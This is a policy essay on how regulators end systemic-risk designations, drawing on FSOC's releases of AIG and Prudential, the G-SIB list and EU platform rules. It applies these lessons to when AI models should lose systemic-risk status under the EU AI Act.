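Defenders of the rescissions can argue that FSOC was correcting a mistake. Customers who can cash in their policies are very unlikely to all do so at once, and Woodall, the council's insurance expert, had made similar objections in the Prudential and MetLife cases. McWatters called the new analysis of AIG "more nuanced—and likely more correct". The ACLI (2018), the life insurers' trade association, blamed Prudential's designation on a process that misunderstood the insurance business.

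The critics' best evidence is the timing. The insurer failures that FSOC used in 2017 happened in 1991, so it could have used them in 2013, 2014 or 2015. AIG told FSOC on 1 November 2016 that it would not contest its designation, then asked for rescission in July 2017, after Donald Trump took office and appointed new regulators. AIG had also sold its mortgage insurer in the meantime. Of the ten people who voted to release Prudential, only Watt had been a voting member when FSOC last kept the designation in 2015.

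Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller of the Currency and one of FSOC's new members, objected to designation itself and welcomed the council "getting out of that line of business". Senators Warren and Whitehouse (2017) raised concerns about the role of insurance industry representatives in the AIG decision. Gelzinis (2017), in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake*, accepted that AIG was much smaller and simpler than it had been during the crisis but thought it should have stayed under stricter supervision. Kress, in *The Last SIFI*, called the release of Prudential unwise and illegal.

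Woodall had joined the unanimous vote to designate AIG in 2013 and now voted to release it, so a change of membership doesn't explain every vote. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Lifts Systemic Risk Tag on Slimmed-Down AIG* (2017) reported that Janet Yellen, the Federal Reserve chair, also voted for release. In *Statement of Chair Janet L. Yellen on the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Decision*, Yellen (2017) nevertheless said that regulators had acted sensibly when they designated the company.

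The case for releasing AIG is therefore reasonable, though not as strong as the case for GE Capital. The case for releasing Prudential is weaker, at least as an account of what had changed since 2013. The old estimate of withdrawals was probably too high, but there was little data to support a better one, and FSOC went from giving the company little benefit of the doubt to giving it a lot. Outsiders can't settle the question because FSOC blacked out most of the figures on how much money customers could withdraw.

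### MetLife's exit through the courts

In March 2016 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded MetLife's designation. The judge found that FSOC had departed from its own 2012 guidance without explaining why. FSOC had said in the guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it did not do so for MetLife. It had also assumed that MetLife's distress would cause serious losses elsewhere without properly estimating them, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company.

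The government appealed the ruling against MetLife's designation, then dropped the appeal in January 2018. The ruling had already ended the designation, although Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Label on Prudential* (2018) counts the dropped appeal as FSOC lifting MetLife's label. FSOC never found that MetLife had stopped meeting the standard, so it gave no explanation comparable to those for AIG and Prudential.

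Because the appeal was dropped, no higher court decided whether FSOC must weigh costs or estimate the likelihood of distress. AIG and Prudential cited the MetLife ruling in submissions to FSOC during their own reviews. In AIG's case, FSOC replied that the ruling applied only to MetLife.

### Three changes of policy in seven years

A month before Prudential lost its designation, the Treasury said it was planning a process aimed at activities instead of individual firms, according to American Banker's *Prudential, the last nonbank SIFI, sheds the label*. FSOC adopted this activities-based approach in December 2019. It would first look for risky products and practices across a market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed, which it expected to happen rarely.

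The 2019 guidance also required a cost-benefit analysis and an estimate of how likely the company was to fall into financial distress. Both requirements matched criticisms in the MetLife ruling. The Financial Stability Oversight Council removed them in November 2023, along with the rule that it address risky activities before designating individual companies. It argued that waiting for other regulators could prevent it from acting in time, and that nobody could estimate the benefits of avoiding an unpredictable crisis. It still expected to deal with most risks through existing regulators.

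| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities first | Yes | No, designation is on an equal footing with other tools | Yes |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Required | Dropped | Required |
| Likelihood of distress | Assessed | Dropped | Assessed, but distress need not be reasonably likely |
| Threat to financial stability | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity | Severe damage to the economy |

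The proposal in the Federal Register largely restores the 2019 policy. In some cases, FSOC would also notify a regulator of a risk in writing and ask it to explain, by a set date, what it planned to do. FSOC would also consider whether regulation itself endangered financial stability by holding back growth.

The proposal's main new protection for companies is an off-ramp. After its preliminary review, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take to address the threat, and would generally give them 180 days to act before moving towards designation. Under the 2023 guidance, staff already tell a company which risks they have found, but the company has no set period to fix them.

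Starting with activities makes good sense for life insurers. Many of them sell policies that customers can cash in, so designating one insurer leaves the same risk at its competitors and may put the designated company at a disadvantage. When Woodall voted to release AIG, he similarly wanted FSOC to keep watching the annuity business and to consider recommending stricter standards to state regulators. The approach works less well when the danger comes from one company's size or funding, as it did with GE Capital, or when no regulator has authority over the practice. FSOC's recommendations to regulators are also nonbinding.

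FSOC is not known to have finalised the proposal or to have designated any company since MetLife in 2014, even under the more permissive 2023 guidance. If it designates a company under that guidance, the company will probably cite the MetLife ruling. The ruling doesn't bind other judges, but no higher court has rejected it.

### Making a political exit visible

FSOC's safeguards did not stop the council from releasing AIG and Prudential after its membership changed, but they let outsiders see how it justified the releases. Because FSOC published its reasons, anyone can compare how it treated withdrawals in 2013 and in 2017. Gruenberg's dissent drew attention to the changed assumptions, which most readers would have missed in such a long document.

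Using the same test to designate a company and to release it also helped. FSOC couldn't release Prudential just because supervision was expensive or unpopular. It had to conclude that the company's distress could no longer threaten financial stability, and so had to explain why its assessment had changed. Watt's objection shows a gap in this safeguard, since FSOC tested both companies on only one of the two legal grounds.

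Article 52 of the AI Act has a version of the same-test rule, because the European Commission must use the Annex XIII criteria both to designate a model and to reassess it. But the Article doesn't require the Commission to publish its reasons, and the Commission doesn't publish dissents. If it ended a model's designation under political pressure, outsiders might find out only when the model's name disappeared from the public list, and no such list has been found.

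The Commission could fix much of this without changing the law by publishing a short explanation of each release from designation. The explanation should separate changes in the model and its use, changes in competing models, and changes in the Commission's methods. If the method has changed, the Commission should also apply the new one to the original evidence.

Suppose the Commission designates Birch, the invented model below the compute threshold, mainly because it scores 70% on a test of cyber skills and the Commission regards 60% as dangerous. A year later Birch still scores 70%, but the Commission raises the danger level to 75% and ends the designation. By the new standard, Birch should never have been designated. If the Commission admits this, outsiders can ask whether the new level is sensible, and providers of similar models can ask for the same treatment.

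### Would an off-ramp suit AI models?

An off-ramp appeals to regulators because a company has the strongest reason to remove a risk when doing so will spare it the designation, and the regulator may get the improvement without a long dispute. An AI provider could withdraw a dangerous tool or retrain the model, and the Commission could test the result before deciding whether to designate it.

The off-ramp's 180-day length is the problem, because a provider with a short release cycle might never come under the extra duties, even though customers were always using one of its risky models. If the Commission had offered Birch an off-ramp on 1 February 2027, it would have lasted until 31 July. By then the provider might have replaced Birch with a model from a new training run, and could ask for another 180 days. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.6 Sol in about seven months, which suggests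 how much can change in that time. Renaming a model from the same training run shouldn't restart the 180 days, but a new run would.

Delay is also more dangerous with a model than with an insurer. FSOC worries about what would happen if a company became distressed, and most companies won't in any given six months, but a model that can help with cyberattacks can do so on the first day of the off-ramp. FSOC's objection to the 2019 policy, that waiting for others to act could mean acting too late, is therefore stronger for AI.

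An off-ramp would make no sense for models above the compute threshold, which already have systemic-risk status and the duties that come with it. A much shorter one could work for a model the Commission is considering designating under Article 52(4). The Commission has to hear the provider first, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its decision, so it could allow about 30 days for a specific fix. It should do so only if the provider agrees to secure the model and report serious incidents in the meantime, and should designate the model at once if the provider breaks that promise.

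A longer period would be reasonable when the Commission is concerned about the number of users, because a provider can reduce that number gradually and the Commission can check it from account records. Even then, the Commission should count the time a provider has already had for one model before granting it more time for the next model.

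## Lists recalculated from fresh figures

FSOC had to vote before GE Capital, AIG or Prudential could lose its designation, but a large bank can lose a comparable status without requesting it. Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up in 2009, publishes a list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The Basel Committee, an international body of banking regulators, calculates a score for each bank from new figures, and a bank that scores below the cutoff normally drops off the list.

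The latest list, of 25 November 2026, has the same 29 banks as the one before. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that the membership has not changed since 2023.

### From balance sheets to a score

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method. The Committee collects figures from the world's 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. Each bank reports 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20% of the score:

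| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities outstanding |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients; payments; underwriting; trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; assets with no observable market price; securities held for trading or available for sale |

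For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for the whole sample and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures therefore scores 300 basis points for size. The Committee then averages the indicators in each category, giving underwriting and trading volume half weight each, and averages the five category scores. A bank with 130 points or more is a G-SIB.

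Spain's Santander scored 208 points based on its figures for the end of 2025, according to OKdiario's *Banco Santander gana más peso en la banca mundial* (2026). It scored 493 for cross-border activity, 178 for size and 166 for complexity, which leaves an average of about 100 for the other two categories. Without its large foreign business, Santander would be close to or below the cutoff.

G-SIBs fall into "buckets" 100 points wide. A bank in the lowest bucket, from 130 to 229 points, must hold extra shareholders' capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that gives more weight to riskier loans and investments. For a bank with €500 billion of such assets, that is €5 billion. The requirement rises to 1.5%, 2% and 2.5% in the next three buckets. A fifth bucket, at 3.5%, is empty and meant to discourage the biggest banks from growing further. Under the Financial Stability Board's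 *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), G-SIBs must also be able to absorb losses in a failure, plan for an orderly wind-down and meet higher supervisory expectations.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. FSOC has taken the same approach since 2023.

### Limited room for judgement

A formula produces the list, but supervisors can propose a different result. The FSB and national authorities make the final decision in consultation with the Basel Committee. The Committee expects departures from the formula to be rare, and requires documented evidence that others can verify. To justify a different result, supervisors can't argue that a bank is unlikely to fail or that its home country is good at dealing with failing banks.

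A home supervisor needs a stronger justification to seek a lower capital requirement for its own bank than to seek a higher one, while a foreign supervisor needs a stronger justification to seek a higher one. This is a sensible precaution against national favouritism, and FSOC has nothing like it because all its members come from one country.

There is more room for political influence over the formula itself. In 2013 the Committee found that substitutability was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. A bank with 1,500 points for substitutability and 200 in each of the other four categories would score 460 without the cap, which requires 2.5% of extra capital, and 260 with it, which requires 1.5%. One such decision can matter more to a bank like this than years of restructuring. But the Committee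 makes these decisions in public and for all banks at once, which makes it harder to do one bank a favour.

### When a change takes effect

The 2026 list of global systemically important banks uses figures from the end of 2025. BNP Paribas moved up a bucket, and its additional capital requirement will rise from 1.5% to 2% on 1 January 2028, as Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) reports. The increase will take effect two years after the date of the figures.

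Decreases take effect faster than increases. Under the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*, a bank whose score falls into a lower bucket should get the lower requirement immediately, unless its national authority decides to delay it. Japan's MUFG, which moved to a lower bucket in 2026, can benefit from this rule.

A bank that moves back and forth across the cutoff benefits from the different delays. If its figures fell below the cutoff for only one year, so that it left the list in November 2027 and returned in November 2028, it could go without the extra capital for just over two years, until 1 January 2030. A domestic requirement may take its place. Santander must hold 1.25% in 2027 because of its importance in Spain, and only the higher of the two requirements applies, so leaving the G-SIB list wouldn't reduce its capital requirement that year.

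### A bank that stands still

Because each indicator is a bank's share of a sample total, the bank's score can fall without any change at the bank. If a bank has 135 points and all the sample totals grow by 8% while its own figures stay the same, its score becomes 135 / 1.08 = 125 and it drops off the list.

Growth of 8% is realistic, since total exposures rose by 7.7% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, according to the yearly totals on the Basel Committee's page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. Growth in other totals ranged from 2% for cross-border liabilities to 26% for underwriting. A bank that had 135 points on every indicator and reported the same euro figures a year later would have fallen to 124 points.

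Totals can also shrink. Between the end of 2016 and the end of 2017, total exposures fell by 3.8% and assets without an observable market price fell by 23%. Under the weights that applied then, a bank with 125 points on every indicator would have risen to 132 and joined the list even if its own figures had not changed.

Exchange rates cause some of these movements, because the Committee converts all figures into euros. The dollar fell against the euro in 2017, which made American banks look smaller and gave banks that do most of their business in euros a larger share of the total.

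The obvious objection is that a bank doesn't become less dangerous because others grow. If the bank whose score dropped from 135 to 125 then failed, its creditors would lose as much as they would have before the drop. The Committee would presumably answer that a larger banking system can replace the bank's services more easily and absorb the losses better. That is plausible if the system has grown soundly, but not if every bank has simply borrowed more. No bank's score would change if all the banks doubled their derivatives in the same year.

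### Banks that left, and one that came back

The FSB removed the French group BPCE from the list in November 2017, as GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks* reported, and put it back a year later. BPCE is still on the list in 2026. Its return was based on figures for the end of 2017, when the totals had shrunk, so it may have crossed the cutoff partly because of other banks and the exchange rate. Its own business also changed that year, and the totals can't show how much each factor contributed.

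Royal Bank of Scotland and Nordea left the list in 2018, on the same year's figures. A typical bank would have gained points that year by staying the same size, so both had probably shrunk relative to the rest. The cause is fairly clear for Royal Bank of Scotland, which spent years after its 2008 rescue by the British government cutting its investment bank and selling foreign businesses, including Citizens in the United States. It is less clear for Nordea. The bank moved its headquarters from Sweden to Finland a few weeks before the list came out, but the figures predate the move.

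UniCredit and Credit Suisse left the list in 2023, and China's Bank of Communications joined it. Credit Suisse had nearly failed that spring, and UBS took it over in June. The 2023 list used figures from the end of 2022, and the Basel Committee's sample for that date still includes Credit Suisse as a separate bank. Its removal must therefore have depended on the takeover, not just on a fall in its score. This shows why a formula that uses old figures needs some room for judgement.

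UniCredit's exit looks like an ordinary fall below the cutoff. Growth at other banks can explain only a small part of it, since a typical bank that stayed the same size in 2022 would have lost about 3% of its score. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) doesn't publish reasons for each bank. When Deutsche Bank moved down a bucket in 2025, the FSB said only that the changes largely reflected the complexity of banks' activities (Financial Stability Board, 2025).

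### Exits by user numbers

Two EU laws on online services also allow a designation to end based on a service's figures. One is the Digital Services Act, whose threshold of 45 million monthly EU users applies to both platforms and search engines. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine on 31 August 2026, the same day it designated Reddit and Roblox. The Commission must end a designation if the service stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year.

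Stripchat, the video platform whose provider disputed the Commission's count of its users, lost its designation this way in May 2025, after about a year and a half. The provider asked for release and the Commission then assessed the numbers, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*. The General Court ruled on the original count in October 2026, more than a year after the designation ended. Stripchat still has general duties under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms*.

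The Commission was right to check, because providers supply the numbers. According to heise online's *Digital Services Act*, four large pornographic platforms reported sharp falls in their EU users at about the same time, and three of them fell below the threshold. Simultaneous drops at competing platforms may reflect a new way of counting more than a loss of visitors. The full-year rule also helps, since one low report isn't enough to end a designation.

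The Digital Markets Act has no fixed waiting period. The Commission can reconsider a gatekeeper designation when the facts change substantially, and must review each one at least every three years. In April 2025 it ended the designation of Facebook Marketplace, which had fewer than 10,000 business users in the EU in 2024 and so no longer met the threshold. Meta had applied in March 2024. Like GE Capital, it had changed the facts before applying, in this case by acting against businesses that sold through Marketplace, so the fall in numbers was partly deliberate.

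In both cases the number made the decision easier, but the designation ended only after the company filed a request and the Commission accepted the figures.

### What regular recalculation gains

A bank doesn't have to argue that it has become less important, as a provider requesting reassessment under the AI Act must, and no official has to take responsibility for releasing a particular bank. When the FSB lowered Deutsche Bank's bucket in 2025, it could point to a score and a threshold that the Basel Committee had fixed years earlier. FSOC's release of AIG, by contrast, depended on a disputed count of the votes and a new view of how policyholders behave.

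Banks can also return to the list easily. BPCE came back in the next yearly calculation, whereas FSOC would have to start a new review, hold two votes and offer a hearing to designate AIG again. Banks can return this quickly because the Basel Committee keeps collecting figures from those that have left. Nordea, UniCredit and NatWest (formerly Royal Bank of Scotland) were all still in the sample at the end of 2024. After a successful rebuttal, however, the provider of an AI model no longer has to test it for systemic risks, so the Commission may have little fresh information about it.

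Releasing a bank from the list is also safer when the authority can easily put it back. If the authority can correct a mistaken release within a year, it doesn't need to be as certain as FSOC, whose mistakes may last much longer.

### What it needs

The scores depend on every bank measuring the same things in the same way. The Committee's reporting instructions for the end of 2025 run to 59 pages, and it reviews the data each year from June to August. Correcting one bank's error also changes the other banks' scores, because it changes the total by which the Committee divides their figures.

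Many of the figures also describe a single day, so a bank can lower its score by cutting some business just before year-end and rebuilding it afterwards, which regulators call window dressing. BusinessLIVE's *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (2024) cites an estimate from the Bank for International Settlements that without window dressing, up to 13 EU banks would have faced closer supervision and higher capital requirements. In March 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead, starting in January 2027.

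The same article reports a Committee study that found the G-SIBs' role had shrunk in every category over the previous decade. That suggests the extra capital requirements give banks a reason to become less systemically important. But some of the decline may be window dressing, so the more the study relies on year-end figures, the weaker its evidence of a real change.

A provider of AI models could do something similar by reporting user numbers for a quiet month, or by choosing when to run a benchmark. To prevent this, the Commission would need to use yearly averages and fixed test procedures. It would also need a shorter cycle than the one for banks, where a higher requirement takes effect two years after the date of the figures it is based on. Several generations of AI models would be released in that time.

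### Why compute alone can't release a model

The compute already used to train a model can't fall, unlike a bank's score or a platform's user numbers. If the Commission recalculated the compute every November for Alder, the invented model trained with 1.9 × 10^25 operations, the figure would stay the same or rise.

Under a rule based on compute alone, only a change in the threshold can therefore release Alder. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 and applied the new figure to existing models, the presumption would no longer cover Alder. This would save the Commission the work of examining Alder, but it would also release every other model between the two figures, including any that were unusually capable for their compute.

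The Federal Reserve sets capital requirements for US banks on the G-SIB list partly with a second scoring method, which multiplies each bank's figures by fixed coefficients. Since the method doesn't divide by a yearly total, a bank's score rises as the economy grows, even if the bank is no more important than before. A March 2026 proposal, published on GovInfo, would adjust the coefficients every year for economic growth and inflation. The compute threshold has no yearly adjustment, so the Commission has to decide each time whether to change it.

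Some of the criteria for designating models below the threshold could support regular recalculation. The number of business users or registered end-users can fall. A model's benchmark ranking can also fall if competitors improve, which raises the separate question of a relative rule for AI models. The number of parameters and the original training data, like compute, are facts about how the developer built the model, so they do not fall over time.

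The Commission could end a designation based mainly on reach once the model has stayed below 10,000 business users in the EU for a full year, adapting a rule from the Digital Services Act. It should count the customers of companies that resell access, as Röttger and colleagues recommend, and keep collecting the figures after release. A designation based on the model's abilities should not end this way, since losing customers doesn't change what a model can do.

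## Whether designation should lapse when newer models overtake

Newer models can overtake an AI model within months. The AI Act doesn't state whether the older model then keeps its systemic-risk status, and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities can support either answer.

### Two readings of "most advanced"

The definition compares a model with "the most advanced" general-purpose models. If this means the most advanced models today, a model drops out of the category once the leading models are far enough ahead of it. If it means the most advanced models at the time of classification, the model stays in the category.

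Much of the text favours the reading that designation lapses when newer models overtake. Article 51 covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the required level of capability to change over time. The Commission also has broad leeway to decide which models meet the standard, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary in Technology's Legal Edge.

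The guidelines also contain the best evidence for the reading that an overtaken model stays in the category. The Commission regards a model as classified from the moment it meets the condition, and compares it with the leading models at the time of notification. It does not say that later progress by other models ends the classification. The extra duties last for the model's entire lifecycle, from the start of the large pre-training run through the model's use. The reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) would also have little point if an overtaken model left the category automatically.

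Recital 111, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, leaves unclear whether a model should lose its designation when newer models overtake it. Under the recital, the compute threshold should be adjusted as technology changes. That fits the reading that overtaken models drop out, but the adjustments may apply only to new models. The recital also counts a model's reach, so a very popular model might keep its status even after falling behind.

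An introduction to the EU's code of practice on artificialintelligenceact.eu, apparently by the code's drafters, named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models in July 2025. All three were already on the market, so their providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. If models drop out of the systemic-risk category once newer ones overtake them, these three may leave it before their providers have to carry out the extra duties. Otherwise, their providers will have to carry out those duties in full when the models are about two years old.

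The stay-in reading is the better account of how the status works now. Under the drop-out reading, a provider's duties could end on the day a competitor published its results, without anyone deciding that they should. But the drop-out reading can still help the provider of a designated model. The Commission has to find that such a model has capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to the high-impact standard, and that standard moves. A provider whose model has fallen well behind therefore has a good reason to request reassessment.

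### If the Commission raises the compute threshold

Raising the compute threshold is the most likely way for many overtaken models to lose their designation at once. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but by April the Commission hadn't committed to one, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

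Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Neither that paragraph nor the guidelines cover what happens to models already above the old threshold. Recital 112, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, refers to a model that meets "the applicable threshold", which could mean the threshold in force now or at notification.

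The first meaning is more likely to prevail, because EU courts normally apply a new rule to the future effects of situations that began under the old one. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would probably lose the presumption on the day of the change. Its provider could still face a fine for earlier breaches. After the change, the extra duties would in practice apply to the model only if the Commission designated it.

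A higher threshold might not help every provider. Designations under Article 52(4) would continue because they rest on the Annex XIII criteria. The rejection of a rebuttal might also survive the change, because it is an individual decision, and such decisions normally stand until the institution withdraws them or a court annuls them. If the Commission rejected the rebuttal for Alder, the invented model trained with 1.9 × 10^25 operations, and raised the threshold above that figure a year later, Alder might keep its status even though an identical model whose provider never contested the presumption would lose it.

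The Commission could prevent this by stating in the delegated act which existing models it covers, and by withdrawing the old rejections on the same day. Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object to a delegated act. The Commission could use that time to designate any unusually capable models that would otherwise not be covered.

### Why an overtaken model might no longer need the status

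Users tend to move to newer models, which reduces any harms from the older ones that depend on how many people use them. Providers often speed this up by retiring old models, but customers may resist. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many users had complained. A regulator therefore can't assume that few people still use a model just because newer ones have overtaken it, and should check the user figures.

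Defences can also catch up with a capability. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, partly to give cybersecurity systems time to adapt. If defenders use that time to find and fix the flaws that such a model can exploit, the same model will be less dangerous a year later. The restriction shows that Anthropic expected defences to improve, though not that they have. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a software update cannot protect people from a new virus.

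A third argument concerns marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people could already do without it. An old model adds little if anyone who might misuse it can use a stronger one instead, but this requires the stronger model to be available on similar terms and no harder to misuse. For an attacker who can't get access to Mythos, an older model that anyone can use may still be the best one available. An older model may also remain more useful to an attacker if the newer one has much better safeguards.

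Supervising old models also leaves the AI Office less time for new ones. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the compute threshold within months. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker expected the office to enforce the rules gradually and to concentrate on some areas before others. Limited time is a good reason to give old models less attention, but the office can do that without ending their systemic-risk status.

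### Why it might still need it

A model that newer ones have overtaken can still do whatever it could do on the day of its release. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues left it uncertain how much models from mid-2025 help novices, and the release of better models in 2026 doesn't resolve that uncertainty. If the older models' designation lapsed because newer ones had overtaken them, regulators would stop treating them as systemic risks without knowing how much they help novices.

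New tools may even make an old model more capable. For example, a 2025 model connected to a newer biology system might give more help now than it did in the biology trial, though the trial didn't measure this. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires providers that sign it to update their risk report if extra tools, or more computing power when the model answers, materially change what the model can do.

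If the same tool improves every model equally, an old model becomes more dangerous but stays just as far behind the leaders, so a ranking can miss the change.

Copies of a model can stay in use for years, because businesses build it into their products and may see no reason to replace it. A provider can eventually switch off a model it hosts, but it can't switch off other people's copies once it has published the weights.

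A model's fall in rank is therefore fairly good evidence that it poses less risk when the concern is its reach, and weaker evidence when the concern is cyberattacks. It is poor evidence when the concern is help with a biological weapon, because one user may be enough to cause serious harm and defences improve slowly.

### Four rules for ending the status

An authority could end the status of old models in at least four ways:

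| Rule | How the status ends | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | The Commission accepts a provider's request | No work on models whose providers don't object | Old models keep the status if nobody asks |
| Fixed term with renewal | The term runs out and the Commission doesn't renew it | The Commission has to look at every model | A backlog could release a dangerous model |
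| Distance behind the frontier | The model stays a set distance behind the best one for a set time | Cheap and predictable | Distance doesn't measure danger |
| Absolute danger test | Tests show that the model can't give serious help with specified harms | It concerns the harm itself | The tests are difficult and expensive |

The Act uses the first rule, but only for designated models. Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets no expiry date for designations.

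A fixed term would favour providers whenever the Commission failed to act. If 60 models were designated for two years each, the Commission would have to decide on about 30 renewals a year, and any designation it didn't renew in time would lapse. It could avoid this by extending designations automatically while a review is pending, but then delays could keep every model designated, much as they can now.

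A distance rule, which would end a model's designation once it fell far enough behind newer models, would need almost no work on individual models because the Commission would already have the scores. Article 51(3) lets the Commission "supplement benchmarks and indicators", so it might be able to introduce such a rule by delegated act. A danger test for ending designation would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act, since the current definition of high-impact capabilities depends on comparison with other models.

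### A distance rule applied to GPT-4 and GPT-5

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose every model in this example has systemic-risk status when it is released, and loses it once it has been at least 15 points behind the best model on the index for 12 months. Both thresholds are invented, but the scores below are Epoch's.

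OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it scores 125.8. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7, 16.9 points higher. GPT-4 would therefore have lost its status in December 2025, 20 months before OpenAI had to comply with the Act for a model that was on the market before August 2025.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 167, 17 points higher, so GPT-5 would lose its status in September 2027. If GPT-5 counts as a new model rather than a version of an older one, the extra duties would have applied to it for about 25 months.

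The frontier rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. At that rate, a model that leads the field on release would fall 15 points behind in just under a year and lose its status about a year later. A model released 10 points behind the frontier would lose its status after about 16 months.

The result depends heavily on the chosen margin. With a margin of 18 points instead of 15, o1 would not have been far enough ahead of GPT-4 to start the clock for it, but GPT-5 would have been, and GPT-4 would have lost its status by August 2026. The clock for GPT-5 would not have started, because GPT-6 Astra is only 17 points ahead of it. Epoch also revises its scores (one edition of the index gives o1 142.3 instead of 142.7), so the rule would have to specify which edition counts.

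The rule would need at least two safeguards. Because all versions from one pre-training run count as the same model, a model should be scored by its best version, and the countdown to lapse should stop if an upgrade brings it back within 15 points. The comparison should also exclude models that only vetted customers can use. Otherwise a restricted model like Mythos could start the countdown for every model the public relies on, including some released that month.

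### Where a danger test gives a different answer

Suppose the authority decides that any model scoring above 145 could give serious help to an attacker. A real test of danger would measure specific skills, because a general index doesn't show what a model can do in virology or hacking, but a single threshold makes the comparison easy. The table also includes a designation that lasts two years from release and isn't renewed.

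| Model | Score | Two-year term ends | Distance rule ends the status | Danger line at 145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | March 2025 | December 2025 | Never has the status |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | December 2026 | By September 2027 | Never has the status |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150 | August 2027 | September 2027 | Keeps the status |

All three models eventually lose their designation under the distance rule. The danger test keeps GPT-5 designated however capable its successors become, but o1 would not have met it even in December 2024, when o1 led the field.

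Later events would also affect the tests differently. If new tools allowed o1 to perform like a model with a score of 146, the danger test would bring it into the regime. The distance rule would probably still release it, since the leading models could use the same tools. If defenders fixed most of the flaws that GPT-5 could exploit, the authority could raise the danger line to 155, and GPT-5 would leave because it had become less dangerous. If AI progress stopped, the distance rule would never release another leading model, even a harmless one.

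A danger test is better in principle, but METR's time-horizon estimates and the biology trial show that regulators don't yet have good enough measurements to rely on it alone. The Code of Practice is a starting point, because providers that sign it have to define measurable capability levels for the main systemic risks. But each provider sets its own levels, so the Commission would first have to agree on common ones.

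Until then, it would be safer to use a distance rule to choose which models to review than to let their designation lapse automatically. When a model has been 15 points behind for a year, the Commission could check its user numbers and its results in the few most dangerous fields, and end the designation if neither gives cause for concern. This would mean deciding on a few old models each year, a small amount of work that is worth doing to avoid ending a dangerous model's designation by formula.

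### Lighter duties under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice already requires less reporting on some overtaken models without ending their systemic-risk status. A provider normally has to send the AI Office an updated risk report at least every six months, but only for its most capable models on the market. Once the provider releases a clearly better model, the older one may no longer need these regular updates. The provider must still update the older model's report if there are reasonable grounds to think that its safety case no longer holds.

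The Code also has lighter rules for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider compares the model with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. Three conditions apply to the comparison:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
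- No known difference in design, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

Suppose the provider of Birch, the invented model below the compute threshold, releases a stronger model called Cedar. The provider completes the full risk assessment for Cedar, finds the risk of cyberattacks acceptable and sends its report to the AI Office. If Birch meets the three conditions, the provider no longer has to arrange outside evaluations of Birch's cyber risk or give outside researchers free access to study it. If Birch meets them for every systemic risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly reports. The provider still has to monitor Birch and report serious incidents. If Cedar later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

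The FAR.AI talk gives a similar example, in which a developer simultaneously trains three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it can treat them more lightly.

Unlike a distance rule, this rule depends on safety as well as rank. The provider must know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well. The Code assumes that providers know their own models this well, but for another company's model the provider would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters. A competitor's better model therefore rarely helps the provider, which is sensible because a better model elsewhere is no evidence that the older one is safe.

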